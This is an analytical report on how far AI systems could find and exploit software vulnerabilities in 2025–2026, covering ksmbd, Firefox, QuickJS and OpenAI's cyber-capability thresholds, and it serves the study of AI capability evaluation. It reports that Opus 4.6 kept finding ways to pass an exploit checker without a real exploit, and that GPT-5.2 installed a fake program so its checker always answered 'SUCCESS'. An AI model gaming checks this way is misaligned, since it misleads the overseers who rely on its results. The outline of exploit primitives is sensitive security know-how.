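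The report on the logoff flaw showed that Heelan's proposed fix for the Kerberos flaw was inadequate. He had suggested clearing the pointer as soon as ksmbd released the user record. The logoff code already did this and was still vulnerable, because a thread serving another connection could use the record after its release but before the pointer was cleared. Heelan had used sessions shared between connections to reach an earlier ksmbd flaw, but he had not thought of them when he wrote the fix.

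He then went back to o3's reports on the Kerberos flaw. Some contained the same mistake, but in others o3 had found that clearing the pointer was not enough. Heelan concluded that, in theory, he would have written a better fix with o3's help. In practice, he said, there were probably too many false reports for him to have read each one closely enough to notice the problem.

### How the work was divided

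Heelan did much of the hard part of discovery himself. He picked ksmbd out of a kernel with tens of millions of lines of code and decided which parts of it to give o3. He also named the type of flaw to look for and explained what an attacker could do. He had already found a flaw involving the same user record, which must have made it easier to recognise a true report of a second one. Commenters on Hacker News also pointed to his familiarity with the code. One said that many people who use AI cannot reliably tell its true reports from its false ones, so open-source projects receive a lot of spam.

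o3 connected the logoff code with the rules for shared sessions and described the order of events that caused the error. Heelan had missed this, although he knew the code well and had used the same property of sessions before. The result is good evidence that o3 could sometimes work through a difficult concurrency problem in code that someone else had selected.

Ksmbd was also an easier place to find a new flaw than the core of SQLite or V8, so the find is weaker evidence of skill. The security company Doyensec had been looking for flaws there too, partly by fuzzing it with realistic sequences of messages. Its *ksmbd vulnerability research* (2025), published in January, described three flaws that an attacker could exploit without logging in, and the researchers had found others. Serious flaws were still turning up well over a year after Heelan's find. *Two CVSS 9.0 Linux KSMBD RCE Flaws Disclosed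 on Public Mailing Lists* (2026), from The Hacker News, a news site unconnected with the forum of the same name, reported two with severity scores of 9.0 out of 10, one of them exploitable without logging in.

Another objection came from a reader called Ryan, who argued in the comments on Heelan's post that language models only predict which characters come next and do not understand code. He was therefore not surprised that the new flaw was closely related to the one in the benchmark, and he thought that Heelan, not the model, had discovered it while reviewing the model's false positives.

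Heelan replied that he had given almost no thought to whether models reason. He said readers could replace "comprehend" with "solve", as they would if a fuzzer had dealt with a similar problem. If the answers could be checked, he said, it would not matter if 99 per cent of them were nonsense. He found it more useful to think of a model as something like a fuzzer, which produces many samples for somebody to filter.

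This answered the argument about understanding but not the one about similarity, which matters more to the strength of the evidence. Both flaws involved releasing the same record too early, and Heelan had asked o3 to look for that type of flaw. The result therefore doesn't show that o3 would have found an unrelated kind of mistake, or picked the right code to examine in a larger program. But Heelan describes giving o3 background on ksmbd, not an account of the Kerberos flaw, so it probably had no example to copy. The two flaws were alike mainly because ksmbd's code contained two similar mistakes. The logoff flaw also depended on two connections sharing a session, which Heelan had overlooked when he fixed the Kerberos flaw. Someone looking only for copies of the Kerberos flaw as he understood it could have missed the logoff flaw.

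### From the report to an attack

In its report, o3 described the logoff flaw as leading to "arbitrary code execution in kernel context", but this was a prediction. Heelan's post includes no exploit and does not describe a crash caused by the flaw. The evidence that the flaw was real is o3's explanation, which Heelan checked against the code, and the kernel developers' fix. This is good evidence of a vulnerability, but the find was at an earlier stage of exploit development than Big Sleep's first SQLite flaw, for which Google had at least an input that halted the program.

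To exploit the flaw, an attacker would first have to win a race over the network. A request on one connection would have to use the record after a logoff on the other had freed it, but before the kernel cleared the pointer to it. By o3's account, a slightly later request would instead cause a kernel error that could deny service to other users but would not give the attacker control. The attacker would also have to fill the freed memory with chosen data before the request used it.

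Even then, the attacker would not yet have a useful primitive. In the examples in o3's report, ksmbd reads the record to check whether the user is a guest, compare one user with another, or get the user's identification number. None of these is an obvious way to write to memory. The model also predicted a controlled overwrite of kernel memory, but it did not explain which later use of the record would cause one. An exploit developer would have had to find such a use or turn a bad read into something more powerful. They would then have needed to get around the kernel's address randomisation, redirect the kernel's execution, and keep the machine running afterwards.

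None of this proves that the flaw was unexploitable. Doyensec's *ksmbd* (2025), which describes how the company's researchers exploited a different ksmbd flaw, notes that use-after-frees have a reputation for almost always being exploitable. The researchers first tried several, but many required races and precise timing, so they set those aside and looked for flaws they could exploit more reliably. The logoff flaw also requires a race and precise timing.

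Heelan's experiment provides almost no evidence about whether o3 could have written an exploit. He did not ask it to, and without tools it could not have tested one. He told expert exploit developers that AI models were not about to replace them, and only later tested how well models could write exploits. A reader in May 2025 could reasonably have concluded that o3 understood enough about the flaw to help a skilled attacker get started. o3's confident statement about code execution added little evidence, because that is the standard warning about a kernel use-after-free.

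### Databases that call the find an exploit

Anyone who looks up the flaw in a vulnerability database may think somebody has published an exploit. In November 2025, staff at the US National Vulnerability Database tagged two links in its entry as "Exploit", according to the change history in CVEfeed's *CVE-2025-37899* (2025). One link leads to Heelan's post explaining how he found the flaw, and the other leads to a Hacker News discussion of the post. Heelan's repository contains his prompts, the code he gave to the models and sample reports.

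Other databases repeated and strengthened the claim. CVELogic's *CVE-2025-37899* (2025) rates the flaw "Exploit Available" and warns that public exploits exist, but its two references are the ones created by those tags. CVEfeed lists 17 public repositories under "PoC/Exploit". One is Heelan's, and others are reading lists or weekly AI news collections that mention the flaw. EIP's *CVE-2025-37899* counts three public exploits but classifies all three as write-ups. By its own description, Heelan's repository contains no exploit code, and one of the others concerns a different flaw, in a program called Ollama. VulDB's entry correctly reports that no exploit is available, although it also describes exploitation as easy.

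As with Chrome's ratings, the severity scores do not show whether an exploit exists. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-37899* shows three scores for the flaw side by side on the same ten-point scale:

| Source of the score | Score | Where the attacker starts | Difficulty of the attack | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red Hat | 4.7 | On the machine | High | Loss of service only |
| National Vulnerability Database | 7.8 | On the machine | Low | Loss of secrecy, integrity and service |
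| CVE.org | 8.8 | On the network | Low | Loss of secrecy, integrity and service |

Heelan called the flaw remote, which agrees with the network score. Red Hat's assessment better reflects the difficulty of the race condition, although it treats the attack as local. The "low" ratings can also mislead readers because some sites automatically turn them into sentences. CVELogic, for example, says an attack would involve "no weird race conditions", although the flaw is a race condition.

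EIP makes the more serious claim that attackers have used the flaw against real targets. It cites a list of exploited vulnerabilities kept by the security company VulnCheck and gives a date of 9 October 2025, but does not name a victim or an attacker, or link to a report of an attack. A flaw qualifies for the list under VulnCheck's *Coverage Criteria* if somebody has publicly reported its use in an attack or if VulnCheck's own sensors have detected one. The criteria do not show which applied here. EIP also gives the flaw a score of 0.0006 on EPSS, which means an estimated 0.06% probability of exploitation activity in the next 30 days. That forecast can't rule out a past attack, but it doesn't support the claim either.

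An attack in October 2025 would have been possible, since links to two more repairs, apparently for older kernels still in use, were added to the flaw's official record that December. But without the original report, the entry in VulnCheck's list is weak evidence that an attack took place. Even a confirmed attack would not show whether o3 could write exploits, because by October anyone could have read Heelan's explanation of the flaw and tried to build an exploit from it.

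## What could be inferred from discovery alone at the end of 2025

By the end of 2025, AI systems had found new flaws in SQLite, Chrome and the Linux kernel, but the finders had published no exploits that those systems had built. Anyone who wanted to know whether such a system could build a full chain had to reason from the finds. The case for thinking it could has four premises:

1. The flaws were new, so the system did not copy them from a published report.
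2. The software was hardened, so only a very able finder could have found them.
3. The AI system did the work.
4. Whoever can find such flaws can probably exploit them too, and link the exploits into a chain.

All four are partly true. The conclusion is still weaker than it looks, because it is about exploiting flaws and nearly all the evidence was about finding them.

### New flaws in hardened code

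Most of the flaws were new, which matters because a language model's training data may describe an old flaw and perhaps include an exploit for it. But an AI system may still have had hints about a flaw that the software's makers did not know about. Google's analysts looked for the SQLite flaw of July 2025 because they had seen signs that attackers already knew about it. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of AI in vulnerability research, counts a find as a discovery only if nobody pointed the system to a candidate. Google has kept its clues private, so outsiders cannot tell whether the SQLite find qualifies.

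The argument uses "hardened" in two senses. A find is impressive if years of testing had missed the flaw, so the premise is about heavily tested software, but the conclusion is about software built to resist exploitation. The shift is easy to miss with V8 because it is hardened in both senses. A system that finds a compiler bug in V8 has done better than the fuzzers, but it has not yet had to get past V8's sandbox, let alone the one around the renderer.

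Even for heavily tested code, the evidence from 2025 was limited. Lbath and colleagues have a separate grade for systems whose reports are right as often as an expert's in code that experts and fuzzers have examined for years. By their dating, no system earned it until May 2026. Chrome's release notes credited Big Sleep with finding flaws in V8 before then, but they don't include how many of its reports were wrong.

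### Who did the work

Lbath and colleagues rate a system's autonomy by how much of the task it leaves to people. Their scale runs from A0, where the system contributes nothing, to A5, where it chooses its own targets and works on many over long periods. At A3, an agent plans and runs the whole task, but a person prepares each target or helps when the agent gets stuck. At A4, it completes the task on a given target without help. A person who only checks the results afterwards does not lower the rating.

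The review puts the first A3 agents in 2024 and cites Big Sleep's early work as an example. Heelan's use of o3 would rate A3 at most, since he chose the code and named the type of flaw to look for. It might not qualify for any level, because a system reaches one only if most of its reports are right, and o3 produced about one true report for every 50 false ones. That rule is better for judging whether a system is dependable than for judging an attacker's prospects, because a patient attacker can discard 50 bad reports to get one good one.

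By mid-2025 the evidence of unattended discovery had improved, though it came from easier targets than browser engines. Companies that pay for reports through the HackerOne platform judged 72 per cent of 886 closed reports from XBOW's agent to be genuine. In August, a system that searched Android apps had 97 per cent of its reported zero-days confirmed. Lbath and colleagues date A4 in both discovery and validation to that summer. They use "validation" to mean proving that a flaw is real, through either a working exploit or a lesser demonstration, so a high rating for validation doesn't imply a high rating for exploitation.

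The review also counts the model and its harness as one system. That suits the question of what Google can do with Big Sleep, but it is less helpful for predicting what someone else could do with the same model, or what a better model would do in the same harness. Measuring each part's contribution requires changing that part and keeping the others fixed. Glazunov and Brand changed the harness by running the same model with and without Naptime's tools, and its score more than tripled with them. Heelan changed the model, giving o3 and two Anthropic models the same code and instructions. Neither experiment measured the person's contribution, which would require giving the same model and harness to people who did not know the target and comparing the results.

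### Successes without a count of failures

In August 2025 Google announced 20 flaws that Big Sleep had found, but did not say how many programs the system had searched or how many attempts had failed. A system that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts can produce the same list as one that succeeds once in five, if its owner can pay for enough attempts.

Outsiders can't fully correct for this. Lbath and colleagues measure the share of delivered reports that are correct, because nobody knows how many flaws a system has missed in real software. A system could score 100 per cent on that measure and still miss almost every flaw. The organisations that build these systems also write many of the accounts of them and choose which results to publish. Figures from the recipients of reports vary widely. The review gives a confirmed share of about 5 per cent at curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, in 2025,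 and 97 per cent at wolfSSL, an encryption library.

Unreported failures matter more for judging the ability to build chains than the ability to find single flaws. A bug hunter can announce any flaw found anywhere, but a chain usually needs a usable flaw at each security boundary. Finding one in Chrome's graphics code does not help if the system can find none in the process on the other side of the sandbox.

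### Why exploitation is a separate problem

The argument depends mostly on its last premise, that those who can find vulnerabilities can probably also exploit them. In *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability*, the security researcher Thomas Dullien explains precisely why one ability can exist without the other.

Dullien starts with the machine the programmer had in mind, which has a fixed set of states and rules for moving between them. The real program imitates that machine on a general-purpose computer, whose memory can hold far more arrangements than the programmer planned for. Some of these arrangements are legitimate because they match a planned state or occur briefly while the program moves from one planned state to the next. Dullien calls the rest weird states, and a vulnerability is a way to get the program into one.

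The program may keep running after this, applying its ordinary rules to memory that no longer makes sense, and each new input from the attacker moves it into another state. In effect, the attacker is programming a computer that nobody designed, which Dullien calls a weird machine. An exploit is a program for this machine that breaks one of the original security rules. The machine is undocumented, so the attacker has to work out what each input does from the code and the machine's starting state.

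Dullien illustrates this with a toy server that stores up to 5,000 pairs of passwords and secrets. When someone sends a correct password, the server returns the matching secret and deletes the pair. An attacker should be able to do no better than guess among about four billion possible passwords. Dullien wrote two versions of the server. One keeps the pairs in a plain array and searches it from the beginning. The other saves time by linking its entries into lists, in which each entry records where the next one is. He then imagined an attacker who could pause either version at any moment and flip one bit of its stored data.

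In the list version, the attacker can use that bit to shift a link, so that the server reads an entry from the wrong starting point. After suitable preparation, this makes the server overwrite someone else's password with a number the attacker can predict. The attacker then sends that number and collects the secret. Dullien proved that flipping a bit gives no significant advantage in the array version. An attacker who can't flip a bit could gain just as much by sending at most 10,000 extra messages.

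Both versions of the program do the same job, and the attacker can do the same kind of damage to each. They differ only in the surrounding data structures. A system could therefore describe a memory error perfectly without establishing whether it is exploitable. In a full chain, exploitability has to be worked out again at every boundary, because a flaw in the browser's main process leads to a different weird machine from a flaw in the renderer.

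Finding vulnerabilities and building exploit chains both require close reading of code and an understanding of memory, and a system that is good at finding flaws can supply the extra ones a chain needs. Big Sleep's recovery from a failed test in 2024 also showed a little of the trial and error involved in exploit development. This suggests that a system good at finding flaws is more likely than other systems to be good at developing exploits, but the discoveries of 2024 and 2025 don't show how much more likely.

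### Why the lack of an exploit proved little

By December 2025, few people had reported trying to use AI systems to exploit the flaws those systems had found, so there were few documented failures. Naptime's success check usually stopped at a crash, and Heelan did not ask o3 for an exploit. Concluding that AI systems could find flaws but not exploit them would therefore have been just as big a mistake.

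Some people may have tried to build exploits with AI without disclosing it. Those who find a flaw commonly give the software maker 90 days to fix it before publishing the details, and a company that only wants the flaw fixed has little reason to publish an exploit at all. Criminals and spies have even less reason to do so. One study cited by Lbath and colleagues found that zero-day attacks lasted 312 days on average before anyone disclosed the flaw. If an attacker had used an AI system to build an exploit in the autumn of 2025, the public might well not have known by the end of the year.

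A failed attempt can also understate a model's ability, because a publicly available model may refuse to write an exploit that it is able to write, or it may lack a debugger. OpenAI says in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for deciding which safeguards a model needs, that it tests versions of its models that almost never refuse, at the highest settings and with the best available harness. It still treats the result of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do, because harnesses and methods keep improving.

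Experts have also often been wrong to call flaws harmless. Dullien lists memory errors in the mail server Sendmail and the web server Apache, as well as random bit flips caused by faulty hardware. In each case, much of the profession was convinced that the error could not be exploited, and then somebody exploited it. He argues that an attacker with enough time to prepare can exploit most memory-corruption flaws, and that the complexity of the target helps the attacker. This weakens any argument that the flaw o3 found was harmless because nobody could see an obvious way to use it.

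Discovering vulnerabilities was not evidence that the systems could also build exploits. It set a lower bound on their ability, and they may or may not have been able to do more. Good evidence of inability would have been a report from skilled testers that a system had failed to exploit a flaw they knew to be exploitable, despite having proper tools and plenty of time.

### A worked example with invented numbers

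Simple arithmetic shows how much each kind of evidence ought to change someone's mind. Every number in this example is invented.

Suppose that before hearing of any find, a reader thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a certain AI system can build full chains. The chance that it would make a find like Big Sleep's is 0.9 if it can build them and 0.45 if it can't. The find is therefore twice as likely if the system can build full chains as if it can't, which is a likelihood ratio of 2. Later the system also builds a working exploit with the browser's sandbox turned off. Among systems that have made the find, the chance of this is 0.8 for those that can build full chains and 0.1 for those that can't, a likelihood ratio of 8. The table applies these figures to 2,000 imaginary systems.

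| | Can build full chains | Cannot | Share that can |
|---|---|---|---|
| All systems | 200 | 1,800 | 10% |
| Those that make the find | 180 | 810 | 18% |
| Those that also build the exploit | 144 | 81 | 64% |

Finding a vulnerability raises the estimated probability that a system can build full exploit chains from 10 per cent to about 18 per cent, so the system probably can't. Nearly every system that can build chains finds vulnerabilities, but so do many of those that can't, which were far more common to begin with. Producing an exploit raises the estimate much further because few systems that can't build chains can produce one, even with the sandbox off.

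Further finds by the same system add little to the estimate. A second find would double the odds again, giving 31 per cent after two finds and 99 per cent after ten, only if the finds were independent, meaning that among systems with the same ability to build chains, one find did not make another more likely. Finds by one system are not independent, because they come from the same harness and similar code. Suppose the 990 systems in the table's second row are the ones that are good at finding flaws. All of them will make a second find and a tenth, and the share that can build chains will stay at 18 per cent. Google's 20 flaws therefore added little evidence about exploitation, and one controlled memory write would have added more than another 20 crashes.

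Unpublished failures also weaken the evidence. Suppose a single search succeeds with probability 0.10 if the system can build chains and 0.05 if it can't. If the company searches only once and succeeds, the odds double, as before. But suppose it makes 50 independent searches and the public learns only that at least one succeeded. The probability of at least one success is 0.99 for a system that can build chains and 0.92 for one that can't. The likelihood ratio falls from 2 to about 1.08, and the reader's estimate rises from 10 per cent to just under 11 per cent.

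The same method shows how far the absence of a published chain should lower the starting estimate of 18 per cent. A system able to build full chains might have only a 0.2 chance of leading to a published one, because its owners may not ask for a chain or may keep it to themselves. In that case, the estimate should fall only to 15 per cent. If the owners had tried hard to produce a chain and promised to publish it, the chance might be 0.9, and the estimate would fall to about 2 per cent.

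### OpenAI's threshold for critical capability

The difference between finding and exploiting vulnerabilities had practical consequences because OpenAI's safety rules depended on it. The *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 sets two thresholds for cyber capability. A model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations. OpenAI must have strong safeguards in place before releasing such a model. A model is Critical if, with tools but without human intervention, it can find zero-days of every severity level and build working exploits for them in many hardened, critical real-world systems. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical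 model until it has specified adequate safeguards.

The public discoveries of 2024 and 2025 support only part of the first condition. They show that AI systems could identify zero-days, and Google's statement about its 20 flaws suggests that one system could do so without human help. They include no functional exploits, let alone exploits in "many" systems. The framework does not define "hardened", but a working exploit has to defeat whatever mitigations the target has, so finding flaws in heavily tested code would not be enough. The other condition requires the model to carry out an attack, and finding flaws in source code is almost no evidence that it can.

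Building a full chain is also different from having Critical capability. A model that built one chain against one browser would not meet a literal reading of the first condition. A model could meet the second condition without attacking a browser if it found some other new way into well-defended networks.

OpenAI stated in the framework that it had no Critical model and expected to update the document before it had one. In December 2025 it was planning as though each new model could reach High, but it did not say that any model had. It described High as the ability to develop working zero-day remote exploits against well-defended systems, or to give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions. That description is more demanding than the framework's own definition of High and closer to Critical, which differs from it mostly in how many systems the model can attack and how little help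 it needs.

The wording of the Critical threshold had barely changed by September 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, repeats both conditions and says the company could not rule out that a forthcoming model, Astra, met them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, also repeats them and concludes that Astra met them. Both posts omit "tool-augmented", but the September post's plainer explanation of the threshold still assumes that the model has the right tools. That explanation also uses the phrase "without a person guiding each step", which is slightly looser than "without human intervention". OpenAI's evidence included working exploit chains, a kind of result that was missing in 2025.

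The wording of this threshold may change. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI promises changes to the framework but gives no new definition of Critical. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company thought the framework, most of which dates from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building.

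## Firefox in early 2026: many flaws found, two exploits built

In early 2026, researchers at Anthropic had the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 look for new flaws in Firefox and then try to exploit the ones it found, a kind of experiment that had been missing in 2025. The model found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks. In several hundred attempts, it built two exploits, which worked only with some of the browser's defences removed.

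### Nearly 6,000 files

By late 2025, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 could solve nearly all of CyberGym, a benchmark in which models reproduce known vulnerabilities. In *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*, Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) describe building a harder test from past Firefox flaws. Its successor, Opus 4.6, reproduced a high percentage of them, but it might have read about some of them during training, so the team asked it to find new flaws in the current version of Firefox.

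The team began with the JavaScript engine, which runs untrusted code from web pages and is easy to study apart from the rest of the browser. After 20 minutes the model reported a use-after-free bug. Three researchers checked it and reported it to Mozilla. By then the model had found 50 more inputs that caused crashes. Mozilla encouraged the team to send everything in bulk without checking each item. The team eventually scanned nearly 6,000 C++ files from across the browser and filed 112 reports.

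In its advisory for Firefox 148, Mozilla (2026) credited the team and Claude with 22 vulnerabilities, of which it rated 14 high, seven moderate and one low. Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team* reports 90 other bugs. Some of the less serious ones were failed assertions, which fuzzers also tend to find, but Claude also found kinds of logic error that the fuzzers had missed.

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) later wrote in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that all 112 reports were true positives. They mean that every report described a real bug, since only about one in five described a vulnerability. That is still much better than o3's roughly 50 false reports for every true one, probably in part because Opus 4.6 could check suspected bugs by running the code.

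Like Chrome's severity ratings, the 14 high ratings don't show that an exploit exists. According to *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, Mozilla gives this rating to flaws that normal browsing can trigger, and judges them by predictable symptoms, such as a use-after-free reported by AddressSanitizer. Mozilla generally doesn't build exploits to check, and assumes that an attacker who tried hard enough might exploit any of these flaws.

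A full chain against Firefox would also need a way out of the sandbox. Mozilla labelled five of the flaws fixed in Firefox 148 as sandbox escapes, and credited all five to people outside Anthropic's team. This may be due more to where the team had looked than to what the model could find. Mozilla later built its own harness, used Opus 4.6 to search for sandbox escapes, and found what it called an impressive number of previously unknown vulnerabilities in code where several processes interact.

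### Several hundred attempts at an exploit

In the second half of the experiment, the team gave Opus 4.6 the flaws it had reported and asked it to exploit them. *Reverse engineering Claude's CVE-2026-2796 exploit*, a companion account by Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026), describes the target as a JavaScript shell, a small program that runs Firefox's JavaScript engine without the browser. The team stripped the shell down to resemble an unsandboxed content process, Firefox's equivalent of Chrome's renderer.

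A script in this shell has no legitimate way to open files. To succeed, the exploit had to read a secret file on the testers' machine and copy its contents to another file. A separate checking program ran each candidate in a freshly downloaded shell. The team had to strengthen the checker several times because the model kept finding ways to pass without a real exploit.

The model built two exploits in about 350 attempts, a success rate of about 0.6 per cent. The attempts used varied hints that pointed the model towards different parts of the code. They cost about $4,000 in total, or about $2,000 per exploit.

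The rate is hard to interpret because nobody knows how many of the flaws were exploitable. If only a few were, the model did better than the figure suggests. The attempts cost only about $11 each on average, and some might have succeeded with more time. Ben Asher and colleagues say the test measured the model's "capability floor". That seems right for attacks on the bare engine, but the result sets no floor for attacks on Firefox as people use it, because the sandbox would have contained both exploits.

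The team repeated the test with five other Anthropic models, including Opus 4.5, and none succeeded. Opus 4.6 succeeded so rarely that one other model's failure is only weak evidence that it is less capable. A model exactly as good as Opus 4.6 would fail in all of 350 attempts about one time in seven. Failures by all five models are harder to explain by chance, although the team doesn't say how many attempts each model had. The team suspected that Opus 4.6 did better because it was more persistent and better at programming.

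In the hypothetical likelihood-ratio example, building an exploit with the sandbox off was much stronger evidence of the ability to build a full chain than finding a flaw was, but the example did not account for 350 attempts. Even so, the two real exploits took the discussion of a major browser's engine beyond crashes for the first time.

### How one flaw became an exploit

The team published a detailed account of one of the two exploits. That exploit used CVE-2026-2796, a flaw in the engine's support for WebAssembly, a format that lets web pages run compiled code. WebAssembly code comes in modules, which can borrow functions from each other or from JavaScript. To protect this exchange, the engine normally refuses a WebAssembly function that expects the wrong kind of data and converts every value that passes to or from a JavaScript function.

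A shortcut meant to speed up certain calls let some functions bypass both protections. This allowed a type confusion, in which one module could send a plain number and another would treat it as the memory address of an object.

The input that Opus 4.6 started from made the engine treat the number 4 as an address, which crashed it. The model recognised that it could replace the 4 with a number of its choice, and it gained its primitives in this order:

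1. It learned where an object was in memory, by sending an object and receiving a number.
2. It forged an object, by sending a number that the engine accepted as an object's address.
3. It read memory at an address it had chosen.
4. It wrote to memory at an address it had chosen.
5. It forged a data buffer that could cover any part of the process's memory, and used this to run its own code.

The first two worked on the first test. Reading memory took longer. The standard method is to corrupt a data buffer, but the model believed this required writing to memory, which it couldn't do yet. It then found that the same type confusion also worked on a kind of WebAssembly object that has fields. When the engine fetched a field from what it treated as such an object, it read from an address the model had supplied. The model checked this by reading back values it had planted. Storing a value in a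 field let it write to memory, and it tried reading and writing in the same test.

Much of this followed textbook methods. The model had written out the general plan while studying a different flaw, a use-after-free, and kept to it after switching to CVE-2026-2796. The method for reading memory is better evidence of skill, because the model got stuck on the standard one and worked out another from the properties of this flaw.

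CVE-2026-2796 was also convenient to exploit. Ben Asher and colleagues write that the crashing input did "95% of the work" for the first two primitives. The model didn't have to refill a freed block of memory or combine several exploits to get past other mitigations. Most of the other flaws were probably less convenient, since 13 of the 22 were use-after-frees, which usually require refilling the block. The team thought this convenience might be why the model succeeded with CVE-2026-2796 and failed with others, but they weren't sure.

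### Heelan's experiment with QuickJS

Seven weeks before Anthropic published its results, AI models had done far better against a smaller JavaScript engine. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Heelan (2026) tested whether agents based on Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 could exploit a flaw in QuickJS, an engine that programmers can build into other software. Another agent based on Opus 4.5 had found the flaw, and no public exploit existed for the models to copy.

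According to *Anamnesis*, Heelan's technical account, each agent received a report of the flaw, an input that triggered it and ordinary debugging tools. Heelan gave no advice on how to write exploits or get around particular defences. In most scenarios he ran each model ten times, limiting each run to 30 million tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. That many tokens cost about $30 with Opus 4.5.

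Every scenario used address randomisation and prevented the processor from running ordinary data as code. Heelan then added further mitigations, including a check that certain calls went only to functions of the expected type, and a protected copy of return addresses, which blocks return-oriented programming. In some scenarios a sandbox stopped QuickJS from starting other programs. The goals ranged from opening a command shell to fetching a file from an attacker's server.

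The agents built more than 40 distinct exploits across six scenarios and solved most of the challenges in less than an hour. GPT-5.2 succeeded in all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 in four. Opus 4.5 failed to produce an exploit that determined every address at runtime, and Heelan didn't test Opus 4.5 on the hardest task because GPT-5.2 had looked more likely to succeed. He warns that ten runs are too few to rank the models. He also didn't measure proper success rates for the harder scenarios, because in three of them he stopped testing a model once it had succeeded.

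In the hardest task, GPT-5.2 had to write specific text to a file with all these defences on. Heelan had also removed the normal file functions from the copy of QuickJS used in the task. GPT-5.2 succeeded by chaining seven function calls through the routine that cleans up when a program exits. The successful run took just over three hours and cost about $50, but Heelan put the true cost nearer $150 because he was running four agents at once.

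As in Anthropic's test, the checks had to withstand cheating, because the count of exploits would have meant little if Heelan had relied on the agents' own reports. Heelan's checker used Opus 4.5 to inspect whether an exploit relied on fixed addresses. In one run, GPT-5.2 installed a fake version of the software that sent this request to Opus, so that the answer would always be "SUCCESS".

### What QuickJS leaves out

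Heelan cautioned that QuickJS, which has about 74,000 lines of code, is at least ten times smaller and simpler than the engines in Chrome and Firefox. He thought models could probably exploit the larger engines already, or would be able to soon, but said nobody could be certain without paying for the attempt. He also noted that the agents had not discovered any general way to defeat the mitigations. They used known gaps, as human exploit developers usually do, but combined them in a new way.

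QuickJS also ran as a single process, so there was no second process to break into. Heelan's sandbox was much looser than a browser's, because it stopped QuickJS from starting programs but let it write to files. Even the hardest task only required GPT-5.2 to write to a file, which it could do with one flaw and without leaving the sandbox.

The flaw also let an attacker choose both the value that QuickJS wrote and its position relative to the start of a memory block that had since shrunk or moved. That control is much of what an attacker needs for a dependable primitive, and far more than Big Sleep's first SQLite flaw gave.

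Opus 4.5 took part in both experiments, so its results help show how far success with a small engine carries over to a large one. It built exploits for QuickJS in most of Heelan's scenarios but none for Firefox's engine under Anthropic's conditions, even with the browser's sandbox removed. Engine size alone may not explain the difference, because the flaws also differed and Heelan's spending limit for one run was almost three times the average cost of an attempt on Firefox.

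Some readers drew broader conclusions. heise online's *AI and Security* praised Heelan for publishing his methods and code, which let others check his results. It also reported that AI had already made exploit development an industrial process, and that a modest budget could now buy working attacks on almost all internet-connected devices. Heelan expected a group's supply of tokens to matter more than its number of hackers, but he presented this as something to prepare for and wrote that "nothing is certain".

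He also asked AI companies to test their models on real, hard targets such as Firefox and the Linux kernel, using unknown flaws, and to publish how much they spent and how many exploits the models built. Finding no exploits would be informative if the spending was very large. Anthropic's study partly met this request by using new flaws in a real browser engine and reporting both figures. But Anthropic removed the sandbox and spent only $4,000, which is too little to show what a determined group could achieve.

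### A gap that favoured defenders

In March 2026, Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them, and that this gap was unlikely to last very long.

The data support the first conclusion for this model and this test. The same system that found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks could exploit almost none of the flaws it was given, even under easy conditions. The size of the gap is less certain. Ben Asher and colleagues say that finding a flaw cost about a tenth as much as exploiting one, but don't say what the search cost. The two totals also measure different things, because any flaw in nearly 6,000 files counted as a find, while each exploit attempt had to start from the flaws already on the list, some of which may have been useless to an attacker.

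Anthropic added that the gap "gives defenders the advantage", which is a broader claim than the data support. Defenders benefited in this case because Mozilla had fixed most of the bugs before Anthropic published its results. An attacker who relied entirely on Opus 4.6 would have found plenty of flaws but had trouble exploiting them. A skilled exploit developer, however, could use the model to find flaws and then write the exploits by hand. Ben Asher and colleagues also expected motivated attackers working with AI models to write exploits faster. The advantage also depended on defenders finding the flaws first and getting the fixes to users in time.

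Anthropic based its forecast that the gap would soon close on the rate of progress. Its companion account reports that Claude's success rate had doubled in six months on Cybench, a set of hacking-competition problems, and in four months on CyberGym. Neither trend directly measured progress in browser exploitation, because CyberGym stops at reproducing a flaw and hacking competitions are usually much simpler than attacks on browsers. The only direct evidence was that earlier models had built no Firefox exploits and Opus 4.6 had built two, which is a very short trend. The forecast also has no clear deadline, because the phrase "very long" is too vague to set one.

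It was still a reasonable forecast. Opus 4.6 had already turned a crash into running code in the engine, so a better model only needed to do the same thing more reliably and with less convenient flaws. The forecast had come true by April, when Carlini and colleagues reported that a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, had built many more exploits from the same flaws. In May, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) described February's best models as barely able to develop exploits with most defences off.

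## Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026: many more exploits from the same flaws

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The company at first gave the model only to selected companies and open-source developers because it was so good at building attacks. Carlini and colleagues published their evidence the same day, including a repeat of the Firefox experiment. Mythos Preview started from the same engine flaws that Opus 4.6 had turned into two exploits, and 181 of its attempts produced a working exploit. In another 29, it gained register control, which means it could set a value the processor was about to use but could not yet run its own code.

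### One set of flaws, two models

Anthropic gave both models the crashes that Opus 4.6 had already found, so Mythos Preview could not build more exploits simply by finding better flaws. Its advantage had to come from judging which crashes were useful and turning them into working exploits.

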